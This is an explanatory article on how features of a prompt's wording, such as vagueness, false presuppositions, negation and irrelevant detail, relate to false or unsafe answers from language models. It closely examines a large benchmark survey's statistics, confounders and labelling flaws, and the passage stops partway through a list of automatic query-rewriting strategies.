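# How the wording of a prompt relates to false or unsafe answers from language models

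## The properties and the two kinds of bad answer

A large language model generates text in reply to a query, which is a question or request from a user. Some replies are false, and some could hurt the person who acts on them. How often that happens depends on the model and the subject, but it also varies with properties of the query's wording, such as whether it names the thing it is about, assumes something untrue, contains a "not", or includes irrelevant material. Researchers have counted these properties in hundreds of thousands of benchmark questions (test questions with recorded answers), added and removed them in experiments, and read records of real conversations, but their results do not always agree.

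### One question, four rewrites

Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph about a town's only bridge, which says the bridge opened in 1932, and asks, "When was the bridge opened?" The model has to find one date and repeat it.

If the user forgets the paragraph and sends the same five words alone, the model has to establish which bridge they mean, from earlier in the conversation or by asking, before it can give the right date. This is underspecification, where the query leaves out information that would settle what the user is asking or what a good answer is. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) call it "lack of specificity" in *What Makes a Good Query?*, a survey of 369,837 benchmark questions. They apply the label when a query is missing a time, place, entity or scope, when it has several plausible readings and nothing to choose between them, or when it sets a task with no clear form. "Tell me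 about Tesla" qualifies because it could concern the company, the cars or the stock, whereas a request to summarize Tesla's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2024 in five bullets is specific enough.

People often leave things out, mostly without harm. Huang's (2025) master's thesis on such queries, *Who won the last elections?*, explains that speakers share a setting and background knowledge, so spelling everything out would waste effort. A model has much less of this shared context. When Huang asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct "When did we become a unified country?", it gave the answer for the United States.

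A presupposition is something a query takes for granted instead of asserting, and it can be true or false. If the prompt includes the paragraph but asks "When did the bridge reopen after the fire?", it presupposes a fire that never happened. The model has to notice the assumption, check it and reject it, even though the question asks for a date. "Central America's Panama seceded from which country in 1903?" presupposes a real secession, while "Who is the king of France now?" presupposes a king who does not exist. Watson and colleagues count both as presuppositions, so their label cannot single out the false ones. Their labeler, itself a language model, marked the property in 321,209 queries, about 87% of the total. Answering as though a presupposition were true is called accommodation. People do this too when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, readily answering "two"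 even though they know it was Noah.

Words like "not", "never" and "without" reverse whatever they apply to, in instructions ("without mentioning formulas") as well as in questions. To answer "In which of these years was the bridge not yet open, 1925 or 1940?", the model must find the opening year, 1932, as before and then choose the year in which the bridge was *not* open. The negation may have to outweigh a very strong association. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The "not" rules out Einstein, but training text pairs him with relativity so often that a model may name him anyway, even if it has all the facts it needs.

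Last, the user could write, "My aunt, who was born in 1928, drove me over it in her blue car. When was the bridge opened?" The model now has to ignore an extra date. Detail is irrelevant if the user could remove it without changing the right answer; Watson and colleagues call this "excessive details". In a request for three causes of inflation, "in the US during 2022" is useful detail because removing it would change the right answer.

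The deletion test is easy to misapply. One example of excessive details from Watson and colleagues is a request to explain a type of neural network "including all mathematical formulas", but asking for the formulas changes what a good answer contains. It is just as easy to mistake an irrelevant detail for a relevant one. Hu and colleagues describe a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. The distance looks like the most useful fact in the query, but it is irrelevant by the deletion test. The right answer is to drive with or without it, because the car has to get there too.

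Length is separate from all four properties. Leaving out the paragraph makes the input shorter and the question harder. Mentioning the aunt makes the input longer but adds nothing useful, and a "not" adds only one word. Watson and colleagues also count any supplied passage as part of the length, so a "long" query in their data may be a short question with a helpful text attached. They also record answerability, meaning whether a query has a verifiable answer given the supplied text or common knowledge. "Will Stock X crash next month?" has no such answer. Answerability overlaps with the other properties. For example, the bridge question can't be answered without its paragraph.

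### False answers and unsafe answers

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported, but usage varies a good deal. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with the word in their titles from five major venues and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They would not count "I don't know" as a hallucination, since a reader who sees doubt has a reason to check.

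Most experiments on wording use a cruder measure, disagreement with a reference answer. By this measure, an honest "I don't know" may count as a failure, and so may a correct answer to a reading of the question that the writer of the reference never considered. Huang suspects that such readings explain some of models' lower scores on underspecified queries.

An unsafe answer could harm the person who follows it, even if every statement in it is true. Say someone asks how to start fasting to lose weight, and the model accurately describes a common schedule. The risk is small for a healthy adult, but the same answer could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) draw this contrast for fasting, heavy lifting and home remedies in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) define safety for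 the individual user who acts on the advice. In their tests, a judging model lowered its rating of the same answers from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

The fasting query is also underspecified, because the asker left out the one fact that determines what a good answer is. Checking a model's answer against a reference answer would not reveal the problem. Conversely, a model that dates the bridge to 1931 has hallucinated but harmed nobody.

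Watson and colleagues had a model answer six paraphrases of each query and labeled the query "Risky" if at least four of the six answers were wrong. The label therefore describes how often the model answers wrongly, not whether the answers are dangerous. A trivia question about a guitarist can be labeled "Risky", and a query can be labeled "Safe" when all six answers match the reference, even if they would harm a particular reader.

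### Why a model answers at all

Given the question "When was the bridge opened?" without context, a person would ask which bridge, but a language model often guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this guessing to two stages of model development.

During pretraining, developers fit the model to a large body of text so that it generates plausible continuations. This works well for things with a pattern, like spelling, but birthdays have none, so if the training text doesn't settle a date, the model can at best produce a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on these errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling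 it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. If benchmarks deducted *L* points for a wrong answer, a guess would score *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

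The effect shows up in real scores. The same researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered nearly everything, with an error rate above 75%, and still came out slightly ahead on accuracy of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. They also asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", with no context. All three invented an expansion and none asked what field the user had in mind. (These are 2025 models, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early ones.)

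This account fits missing knowledge and missing specifics well. It fits the Einstein example less well, because the model may have the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. For such cases, Hu and colleagues' explanation that a frequent association overrides the wording seems more accurate. However, their formal argument assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, and this assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

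### Association, odds ratios and confounding

Suppose researchers collect 200 queries, half vague and half specific, and a model gets 42 of the vague ones and 18 of the specific ones wrong. Vagueness and errors are therefore associated. The odds ratio is a common measure of the size of an association. The odds of an error are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, which is 42/58, or 0.72, for vague queries and 18/82, or 0.22, for specific ones. Dividing 0.72 by 0.22 gives an odds ratio of about 3.3. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that errors are rarer when the property is present. The model made 2.3 times as many errors on vague queries, not 3.3 times, because the odds ratio is noticeably further from 1 than the ratio of error rates when errors are common.

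Now split the same invented queries by whether the user supplied a passage containing the answer.

| | Passage supplied | No passage | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague queries | 2 of 20 wrong | 40 of 80 wrong | 42 of 100 wrong |
| Specific queries | 8 of 80 wrong | 10 of 20 wrong | 18 of 100 wrong |

In a hypothetical case, a model gets 10% of queries wrong with a passage and 50% wrong without one, whether the query is vague or specific. Vague queries have a higher error rate overall only because they come without a passage more often. This is confounding, in which a third factor produces an association between a property and errors. Such a gap is plausible, since in the data of Watson and colleagues 8.0% of queries with a passage were Risky, against 44.5% of open questions without one.

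Researchers can adjust for a recorded confounder, in effect by comparing vague with specific queries within each column, but not for an unrecorded one, such as how obscure the fact in question is.

### What each kind of study can show

A statistical survey of benchmark questions covers a very wide range of queries and can adjust for recorded confounders, but it finds only associations, so it cannot establish that rewording a query would get a user a better answer. Rewriting trials test this by rewording queries and checking whether the answers improve. But a rewrite tends to change several things at once, so when an answer improves, it is unclear which change helped.

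In a paired-prompt experiment, researchers ask the same query with and without one property. If nothing else differs, the difference in errors is the effect of that property, at least for those queries and models. Some of the prompts are artificial because they include details people rarely mention, such as an aunt's year of birth in a question about a bridge. Some properties also can't be tested this way. For example, making an unanswerable question answerable changes its meaning, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge about their own answerability measure.

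Records of real conversations show what people ask and how often the replies look dangerous. They don't include matched versions of each conversation with different wording, so it is hard to isolate causes from them. They also usually don't show what happened afterwards. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used ChatGPT histories donated by users, and had risk scores from a judging model but no health outcomes.

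## A survey of 369,837 benchmark questions

Watson and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research posted their survey in February 2026. Drawing on linguistics, they asked whether features of a sentence that confuse human readers, such as nested clauses or a pronoun with no clear referent, also go along with wrong answers from a language model. Two earlier studies had looked for links between wording and hallucination, and the survey reused the second study's questions and much of its method.

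### Earlier work

In *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances* (2023), Rawte, Priya and colleagues prompted 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 2,500 tweets about New York Times news events. Crowd workers marked the sentences in the output that contained an invented person or place, a false number or a misread acronym. The researchers then scored each prompt for readability, formality and concreteness. Readability depended on the length of sentences and words. The formality score rose with the number of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and fell with the number of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Concreteness was the average of ratings that people had given to individual words, with words like "apple" near the top and "justice" near the bottom.

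More formal and more concrete prompts were associated with fewer hallucinations, and the results for readability were mixed. These findings are hard to interpret because the tweets were about different events. A formal prompt may have drawn fewer errors because the models were more accurate on its subject, and Rawte and colleagues did not adjust for that. Their opening illustration has a similar problem. When asked who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party, a model answered that they were British-owned. When asked which American merchant owned the *Dartmouth*, it correctly named Francis Rotch. The second question is more concrete, but it also reveals that the owner was American, which the model had got wrong.

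The second study produced HalluciBot, a small classifier that reads a query and predicts, before any model answers it, whether the answer will be wrong. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, trained it on the same 13 datasets, totaling 369,837 questions, that the survey used a year later. They had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite each question five times "in radically different ways" and then answer the original and all five rewrites, producing more than 2.2 million answers. A program checked each answer by matching its text against the reference answer. They labeled a question prone to hallucination if any of its six answers was wrong.

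On held-out questions HalluciBot was right 69.5% of the time. That is a modest result, because about 59% of those questions were in fact prone to hallucination by this definition, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 59%. Much of what HalluciBot learned also had little to do with wording. When the researchers told it the scenario, meaning whether the answering model would see a passage, a list of options or neither, its F1 score on validation questions rose from 66.5 to 76.8. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad queries that the classifier catches.)

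Watson, Cho and Srishankar also had a model rewrite the queries that HalluciBot flagged. When the model was given HalluciBot's prediction, 30.2% of the queries moved into the safe class, compared with 14.8% when it was not. But HalluciBot also classified the rewrites, so this mainly shows that a model can write queries that HalluciBot labels safe. The paper's headline figure of 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions also relies on a lenient measure, which counted a question as correct if any one of several generated answers matched the reference. Rewriting without any guidance reached 92.9% on the same measure.

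HalluciBot outputs a probability but does not identify which features of the query produced it. To address this, the survey labels the features and then relates each one to the errors.

### From a question to a label

The 13 datasets include school science exams, trivia quizzes, yes/no questions, math problems and questions about Wikipedia articles. In the extractive scenario, the model gets a passage that contains the answer. In the multiple-choice scenario, it gets a list of options, and in the abstractive scenario, it gets only the question. Three datasets appear in two scenarios each, so there are 16 configurations in total.

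People wrote most of these questions for tests, quizzes or research, with one checkable answer in mind, although Watson and colleagues call them "real-world queries". TriviaQA and HotpotQA supply about 160,000 questions, which is 43% of the total and roughly four-fifths of the abstractive ones. The extractive scenario contains only SQuADv2.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labeled every query for 17 yes/no properties. For each property, it was given criteria and five examples, and had to answer true or false with a short reason. Besides the properties in the bridge examples, the list includes clause complexity (several subordinate clauses), anaphora (a word like "he" or "that one" whose referent is not in the query), rare words, superlatives, and intention grounding (the query makes clear what the user wants done). Software also measured each query's length, its number of clauses and,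 in two ways, how deeply its grammar nests. In the published version, from March 2026, Watson and colleagues count 22 dimensions instead of 17, apparently by adding these four measurements and the scenario.

The next step was to paraphrase the questions. Language models have probably seen these benchmarks during training, often with the answers. If a model has memorized a question word for word, a right answer is little evidence of how well it handles the wording. A paraphrase asks for the same thing but no longer matches the memorized text. The survey therefore uses GPT-4o's answers to six paraphrases of each question, never its answer to the original. The model's randomness setting was high enough that its answers could vary.

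Some evidence suggests that the precaution matters. In the HalluciBot study, GPT-3.5-turbo answered a set of questions six times in their original wording and got all six answers right for 56.4% of the questions. When each question was worded six different ways, that share dropped to 44.3%, and average accuracy fell from 67.9% to 63.9%. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose a rewriting strategy for each query. On many benchmarks in their original wording, the program learned to leave the query unchanged, which the researchers attribute to memorization.

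Part of that drop may come from bad paraphrases, though. In one sample from the extended version of the HalluciBot paper, *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (2024), the original question asks what breaks down decaying plants in moist forests, but a "paraphrase" asks what type of forest such organisms live in. A correct answer to the second question would not match the reference answer to the first. The 2026 survey keeps only paraphrases that score at least 0.85 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to guard against this.

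Paraphrasing can also remove the property that a label describes, and the similarity filter does not prevent this. The 17 labels describe the original query, while the errors come from the paraphrases. For example, another HalluciBot sample asks which biomolecule "does not have" a certain chemical bond, but its first paraphrase asks which one "lacks" it, so the "not" is gone. A faithful paraphrase cannot, however, restore a missing year or name. This would tend to make negation look weaker in the results than underspecification, whatever their real effects.

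### Scoring the answers

A language model acting as judge compares each answer with the reference. Call its verdict *j*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two cruder measures, both between 0 and 1, compare the text itself: *f* is the similarity of the two strings, and *b*, a metric called BLEU-1, is roughly the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. The score is a weighted sum:

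*h* = 0.6*j* + 0.3*f* + 0.1*b*

The cutoff is 0.5. Watson and colleagues write that an answer counts as hallucinated if *h* is *above* 0.5, which would label all the right answers as hallucinations. This is almost certainly a mistake, since Cho and colleagues use the same formula and weights to measure correctness, where a low score means a hallucination.

The formula is also more elaborate than it needs to be, because the judge alone decides the label. *h* is at least 0.6 when the judge accepts an answer and at most 0.4 when it rejects one, even if the wording is nearly identical to the reference, as with "90 °C" for "100 °C". The two text measures can never move an answer across the cutoff. The researchers chose the weights with the help of 100 answers that people had graded, but any weights that gave the judge more than half the total would have led to the same labels.

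The last step is to count the wrong answers out of six. The label is Safe for none, Borderline for one to three, and Risky for four or more.

### The proportional-odds model

These labels are ordered, but the step from Safe to Borderline need not be as big as the step from Borderline to Risky. The proportional-odds model, a standard tool for such outcomes, gives each query a single risk score by adding up one number for each property the query has. Two cutpoints divide the scale into zones for Safe, Borderline and Risky. A higher score makes the worse labels more likely but does not determine which label the query gets.

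In symbols, let *Y* be 0 for Safe, 1 for Borderline and 2 for Risky, and let *k* be 0 or 1. Then

log [ Pr(*Y* ≤ *k*) / Pr(*Y* > *k*) ] = *τ*ₖ − *η*

where *τ*₀ and *τ*₁ are the cutpoints and *η* is the risk score:

*η* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is 1 if the query has the property and 0 otherwise, and each *β* is the model's estimate for that property. Inverting the first equation gives exp(*η* − *τ*ₖ) as the odds of a label worse than *k*. Adding a property therefore multiplies those odds by exp(*β*), which is the odds ratio. For lack of specificity, *β* is 0.868, so the odds ratio is exp(0.868), or 2.38.

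The same factor applies at both cutpoints. By this model, a vague query has 2.38 times the odds of being Borderline or Risky instead of Safe, and also 2.38 times the odds of being Risky instead of Borderline or Safe. The word "proportional" refers to this assumption, and Watson and colleagues report no test of it. The model also assumes that each property contributes independently, so odds ratios multiply. A query that is both vague and negated would have 2.38 × 1.36, or about 3.2, times the odds of one that is neither. The model cannot detect whether negation raises the odds more in a vague query than in a specific one.

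The researchers fitted the model twice. The first version contains only the properties and the four measured quantities. The second adds a term for each scenario and each dataset to adjust for those two confounders. They print odds ratios from the first version but show the second version's estimates only in a chart.

### Which properties go with errors

The table gives the main results. The rank correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a property and the risk label go together across all queries, with no adjustment for anything else. The counts are out of 368,620 queries, 1,217 fewer than the full total, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

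| Property | Odds ratio | Rank correlation | Queries with the property | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 0.27 | 65,839 | 18% |
| Clause complexity | 1.76 | 0.16 | 60,771 | 16% |
| Negation | 1.36 | 0.03 | 15,930 | 4% |
| Excessive details | 1.28 | 0.07 | 7,141 | 2% |
| Anaphora | 1.24 | 0.11 | 80,787 | 22% |
| Presupposition | 1.06 | 0.05 | 321,209 | 87% |
| Answerability | 0.33 | −0.23 | 343,340 | 93% |

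With this many queries, even the odds ratio of 1.06 for presupposition is highly statistically significant, so the size of a ratio matters far more than its *p*-value.

Among the properties associated with more errors, lack of specificity has the highest odds ratio and the highest rank correlation, and it is common. Answerability has the strongest association in the table, and it goes with fewer errors. Its odds ratio is 0.33, so a query that the labeler considered unanswerable had about three times the odds of a worse label. This is close to true by definition, because a model can hardly match the reference for a question that has no verifiable answer. But every question in these datasets has a reference answer, so the labeler must often have considered a query unanswerable for some other reason, such as a missing passage.

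The low figure for presupposition is little evidence about false assumptions, because the label covers both true and false ones. Benchmark writers mostly build questions around facts, so the average could hide a harmful effect of false assumptions.

Clause complexity is harder to interpret. Its odds ratio is 1.76, but the number of clauses, which should measure nearly the same thing, has an odds ratio of 0.77, so more clauses go with fewer errors. The supplied passage may explain the difference. If the clause count includes the passage, as the length does, a high count would often mean that the language model had been given the answer. The yes/no label for clause complexity may be closer to the complexity of the question itself. In any case, the two estimates depend on each other, because the statistical model estimates the label's effect by comparing queries with the same number of clauses.

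Excessive details looks much more harmful elsewhere in the paper, where the researchers compare the predicted probability of a Risky label for queries with and without each property. The median is 30 percentage points higher for queries with excessive details, against 10 points for negation. However, those predictions also reflect the query's other properties. One example asks which city in Utah SkyWest Airlines has its headquarters in, but it also mentions the company's owner and a partner airline, and the sentence is badly tangled. The 30-point difference reflects all the properties of such queries, while 1.28 is the estimate for excessive details with the other properties held constant.

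Several features that trouble human readers made little difference. The odds ratio was 1.10 for rare words, 0.90 for superlatives, and indistinguishable from 1 for named entities and specialized subject matter.

### The scenario matters more than most properties

| Scenario | Safe | Borderline | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive (passage supplied) | 69.0% | 23.0% | 8.0% |
| Multiple-choice | 47.0% | 29.9% | 23.1% |
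| Abstractive (question only) | 33.4% | 22.0% | 44.5% |

An abstractive query was more than five times as likely to be Risky as an extractive one. Some of this gap could come from the datasets, because the extractive questions are all from SQuADv2 and most of the abstractive ones are not. The HalluciBot data allow a fairer comparison because they also include SQuADv2 questions without their passages. On the training portion, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 91.9% of the original questions correctly with the passage and 32.9% without it. Many of these questions make little sense alone. The survey's example of a query that depends on context, "Where did this pattern come from?", seems to have been written to accompany a passage.

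These rates can be used to convert an odds ratio into a change in probability. The abstractive rate of 44.5% gives odds of 0.445/0.555, or 0.80. Multiplying by 2.38 raises the odds to 1.91, which is a probability of 1.91/2.91, or about 66%. The same calculation takes the multiple-choice rate from 23.1% to about 42%, and the extractive rate from 8% to about 17%. The same odds ratio therefore corresponds to an increase of about 21 percentage points in the abstractive scenario but only about 9 in the extractive one.

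This is only an illustration. The ratio of 2.38 comes from the version of the model without scenario effects, so part of it may reflect vague queries being more common in the abstractive scenario, as in the invented example with the two columns. The starting rates are also averages that already include the vague queries. Still, the result is not far from the roughly 20 points that Watson and colleagues find for lack of specificity when they compare otherwise similar queries.

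When the model includes scenario effects, the researchers describe multiple-choice questions as the safest and extractive questions as in between, the reverse of their order in the table. A likely reason is that the model attributes part of the passage's benefit to the length it adds.

In the HalluciBot data, GPT-3.5-turbo answered all six versions correctly for 33.4% of abstractive queries and all six incorrectly for 32.1%, a breakdown the three labels don't show. Rewording therefore made no difference to correctness for about two-thirds of these queries, presumably because the model either had learned the fact or had not. Wording could have affected the result in the remaining third, but chance also plays a part there.

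### Whose errors are these?

Regrouping the HalluciBot results into the survey's three labels gives percentages oddly close to the survey's, with all nine within half a percentage point. Among extractive queries, 69.0% had no errors, 23.0% had one to three and 8.0% had four or more. The corresponding figures are 47.4%, 29.8% and 22.8% for multiple-choice queries, and 33.4%, 22.0% and 44.7% for abstractive queries.

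But the HalluciBot figures are for GPT-3.5-turbo, with different paraphrases and with text matching in place of a judge. Changing the model and the scoring should change the figures considerably. In the trials by Cho and colleagues, for instance, GPT-4o answered 65.8% of unrewritten HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with about 45% for GPT-3.5-turbo in the HalluciBot study. On SQuADv2 with passages, GPT-4o did worse, at 67.0% against about 92%. These differences are very unlikely to cancel out in all three scenarios. More likely, the survey reused the earlier labels, although neither paper mentions it. In that case the odds ratios describe the errors of GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the one the survey names.

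### Is the link with negation minimal or strong?

Watson and colleagues describe the association between negation and hallucination in three different ways. In the introduction, they list negation among the features with "minimal association". In the discussion of the regression, they call it "moderately associated". In the summary of their hypotheses, they list it as one of four properties with "strong positive associations". Another of the four is lack of specificity, whose coefficient is almost three times that of negation.

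The different descriptions match different columns of the table. By odds ratio, negation ranks third among the properties associated with more errors. Applying its ratio of 1.36 to the abstractive rate of 44.5% gives about 52%, a noticeable difference for someone about to send a query containing "not". Its rank correlation is close to zero, at 0.03.

Rarity accounts for some of the contrast. A correlation depends on how much a property explains across all queries, and a property found in 4% of them cannot explain much. As a rough estimate, if queries started at the overall Risky rate of 31% and each property raised the odds by its full ratio, negation would account for about 1,100 of the 115,266 Risky queries and lack of specificity for more than 13,000.

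But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because excessive details are rarer than negation and have a lower odds ratio, yet their rank correlation is more than twice as high. The rest is probably due to adjustment, since the odds ratio compares queries that are alike in their other measured properties, while the correlation does not adjust for those properties. Negated questions may often be easy in other ways, for example because they are short exam questions such as "Which is not an inherited trait in humans?", and that would hide part of the association in the raw correlation. "Moderate" therefore seems the best of the three descriptions for an individual query, and "minimal" is fair for negation's share of all errors in these benchmarks.

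### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Two datasets supply so many of the questions that one of them could account for the whole pattern. To check, Watson and colleagues refitted the model repeatedly, leaving out one dataset each time. Lack of specificity and clause complexity were still associated with more errors, answerability was still associated with fewer, and the order of the leading properties stayed about the same.

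A third property that the paper describes as stable is query–scenario mismatch, which means that a query asks for something the scenario can't provide, such as a date from a passage that isn't there. Mismatch is consistently associated with more errors in the refits, but with slightly fewer in the table of odds ratios, where its value is 0.94. This is probably because the refits include the scenario and dataset effects and the table does not. If so, adjusting for the source of a question is enough to reverse the sign of an association, which is a good reason to treat the smaller ratios in the table with caution.

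The check would also miss a quirk shared by TriviaQA and HotpotQA, because every refit includes at least one of them. It would not catch a consistent bias in the property labels or the grading either, because every refit uses the same labels and grades.

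## Do the properties cause the errors? Statistical checks and rewriting trials

Vague queries get more wrong answers, but the survey's odds ratios can't show whether vagueness is the cause. Watson and colleagues therefore also used propensity weighting, a statistical method for comparing similar queries. Some of the same researchers then tested this more directly by having a program rewrite queries and checking whether the answers improved.

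### Propensity weighting

In the earlier example of 200 invented queries, the model got 42% of the vague ones and 18% of the specific ones wrong, but only because the vague ones usually came without a passage. Propensity weighting corrects for this kind of imbalance. A query's propensity is the estimated probability that it has a property, given everything else recorded about it. Of the 100 queries with a passage, 20 were vague, so a query with a passage has a propensity of 0.2 for vagueness. Likewise, a query without one has a propensity of 0.8.

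Each vague query then gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity. The 20 vague queries with a passage count five times each, because there are too few of them, and the 80 without a passage count 1.25 times each. Their weighted error rate is (2 × 5 + 40 × 1.25) / 200, or 30%. Each specific query gets a weight of 1 divided by (1 − propensity), and the weighted error rate for these queries is also 30%. The weighting removes the 24-point gap, which is the correct result because vagueness had no effect in the invented data.

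In general, let *T* be 1 if a query has the property and 0 if not, let *π* be its propensity, and let *O* be 1 if the query is Risky. The estimated effect is the difference between two weighted averages:

*τ* = Σ(*TO*/*π*) / Σ(*T*/*π*) − Σ((1 − *T*)*O*/(1 − *π*)) / Σ((1 − *T*)/(1 − *π*))

Watson and colleagues estimated how likely each query was to have each property (its propensity) from its 16 other labels, its scenario and its dataset. As a second method, they sorted the queries into ten groups by propensity, compared queries with and without the property inside each group, and averaged the differences. The table gives the changes in the probability of a Risky label, in percentage points.

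| Property | By weighting | By ten groups | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | +21.2 | +19.9 | 0.81 |
| Clause complexity | +10.3 | +8.3 | 0.97 |
| Anaphora | +5.9 | +7.1 | 0.92 |
| Presupposition | +1.6 | +0.7 | 0.84 |
| Negation | no estimate | no estimate | 0.34 |
| Excessive details | no estimate | no estimate | 0.13 |

Overlap indicates whether there are enough comparable queries. If every query without a passage were vague, weighting could not show how a specific query without a passage would have done. The researchers define overlap as the share of queries whose propensity lies between 0.05 and 0.95. They give no estimate for negation or excessive details because too few queries fall in that range.

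However, a property can also score low on this measure just because it is rare. Only about 4% of the queries contain a negation, so the average propensity for negation is about 0.04, which is below the cutoff. Even if negations had been assigned to 4% of the queries at random, which would make the comparison ideal, the overlap would be zero. There are nearly 16,000 negated queries, which may well be enough for a useful comparison. The missing estimates therefore aren't evidence that these two properties are harmless, or that their effects can't be estimated from this data.

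The estimates for the other properties have two weaknesses. First, *O* can be either the observed Risky label or the regression's predicted probability of that label, and the appendix doesn't specify which one the researchers used. If they used the predictions, the 20 points for lack of specificity are mostly the regression's estimate in another form, and the agreement between the two is not additional evidence. Second, weighting is no better than regression at adjusting for unrecorded factors, such as how obscure a fact is.

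### Other explanations for the gap

The survey has two further safeguards: the dataset and scenario effects in the regression, and the leave-one-out check. Neither helps much with a problem that varies between questions within a dataset, or one that affects all the datasets.

The survey includes SQuADv2 questions without the Wikipedia passages they came from. The query "What type of forested areas can be found on the highest terrace?" in the paper seems to be one of them. The passage would have identified the terrace and contained the answer, so a wrong answer without it could be due to either the vague question or the missing information. If a user added the name of the terrace, the question would be specific, but the model might still know nothing about the forests there.

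The dataset and scenario effects can adjust for the average difficulty of these questions, but not for differences between questions that depended heavily on the passage and those that make sense alone. The leave-one-out check is more helpful, because lack of specificity was still associated with errors when the researchers dropped SQuADv2. Judging by the dataset sizes, SQuADv2 supplies only about 27,000 of the 202,248 open questions. The lost passages could therefore inflate the estimate, but they can't explain all of it. The researchers report this check only for the regression coefficients and not for the 20-point estimate, so the size of the inflation is hard to judge.

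GPT-4o gave the presupposition label to 87% of the queries. The label covers both true and false assumptions, so its estimated effect of 1 to 2 points could hide a large effect of the false ones. If 2% of these queries assumed something false, and this made a Risky label 50 points more likely, the average effect would be only 1 point, in line with the published estimate. It is also unclear what counts as a presupposition. GPT-4o found none in a question asking for the scientific name of "the true creature" in the film *Creature from the Black Lagoon*, although the question assumes that there is one. Both safeguards rely on this label, so neither can fix these problems.

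According to the paper, GPT-4o both labeled the queries and answered them. If GPT-4o is unfamiliar with a question's subject, that ignorance may lead it both to label the question unclear and to answer it wrongly. For example, it labeled "What division is the Canadian Army Doctrine of?" as lacking specificity because the meaning of "division" was unclear, but someone who knows how the Canadian Army is organized might disagree. It also considered "Beyoncé would take a break from music in which year?" unanswerable, although she took one in 2010.

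Watson and colleagues assume that mistakes in the labels are random, which would tend to make associations look weaker. But if the model mislabels the same questions that it answers incorrectly, the mistakes could make the association look stronger. Neither safeguard would correct for them, because they would occur within every dataset. The problem is smaller if the wrong answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo, as the matching percentages suggest, but two OpenAI models probably share many weaknesses.

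Some of the labels printed as examples are doubtful for other reasons. GPT-4o labeled a question about who "supervised" a sting operation as containing an ambiguous word, even though it noted that the context made the meaning clear. It also found no constraint in a question about Richard Rodgers's lyricist "prior to Oscar Hammerstein", although that phrase limits the time period. In a later test, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o label 1,000 queries five times each, and its labels for each property agreed at least 97% of the time. This shows that the labels are repeatable, but GPT-4o could still be making the same mistakes each time.

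**Right answers to another reading.** A reference answer usually fits only one reading of a vague query. "What are the two blocks of Catalan?" could be about dialects or, less plausibly, politics. If the model gives a true answer to the unintended reading for four of the six paraphrases, the query is labeled Risky. This is still a bad result for the user, who wanted a different answer, but it isn't a hallucination. Some of the 20 points must come from such cases.

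The dataset effects and the leave-one-out check don't correct this problem, because every dataset uses reference answers. A different judge wouldn't solve it either. Cho and colleagues compared the verdicts of several models on 1,000 queries, and GPT-4o agreed with the newer GPT-5 on 91% of them. But both could make the same mistake, because a judge that compares answers with a single reference will tend to reject the other reading.

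### The direction of the score

As written, the survey's 0.5 cutoff classifies the right answers as hallucinations. If the calculation had followed that rule, every result in the survey would be reversed.

The mistake is almost certainly only in the text, not in the calculation. Under the rule as written, "Safe" would mean that all six answers were wrong. The results would then imply, implausibly, that the model failed every version of 69% of the questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and did much better without the passages. The judge is also instructed to return "true" for a correct answer, which raises the score. Cho and colleagues later checked the formula against answers that people had graded. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right one scored higher about 97% of the time.

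### Rewriting the query automatically

If a property causes errors, removing it should reduce them. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, tested this with a system that rewrites a query before GPT-4o answers it. Accuracy figures followed in the 2026 version, *No One Size Fits All*. The system can rewrite a query in five ways:

- Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps the meaning.
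- Simplifying removes nested clauses and complicated syntax.
- Disambiguating replaces vague references, such as "it" or "last year", with explicit ones.
- Expanding adds details that the query implies, such as a place or a time frame.
- Clarifying adds short definitions of technical terms.

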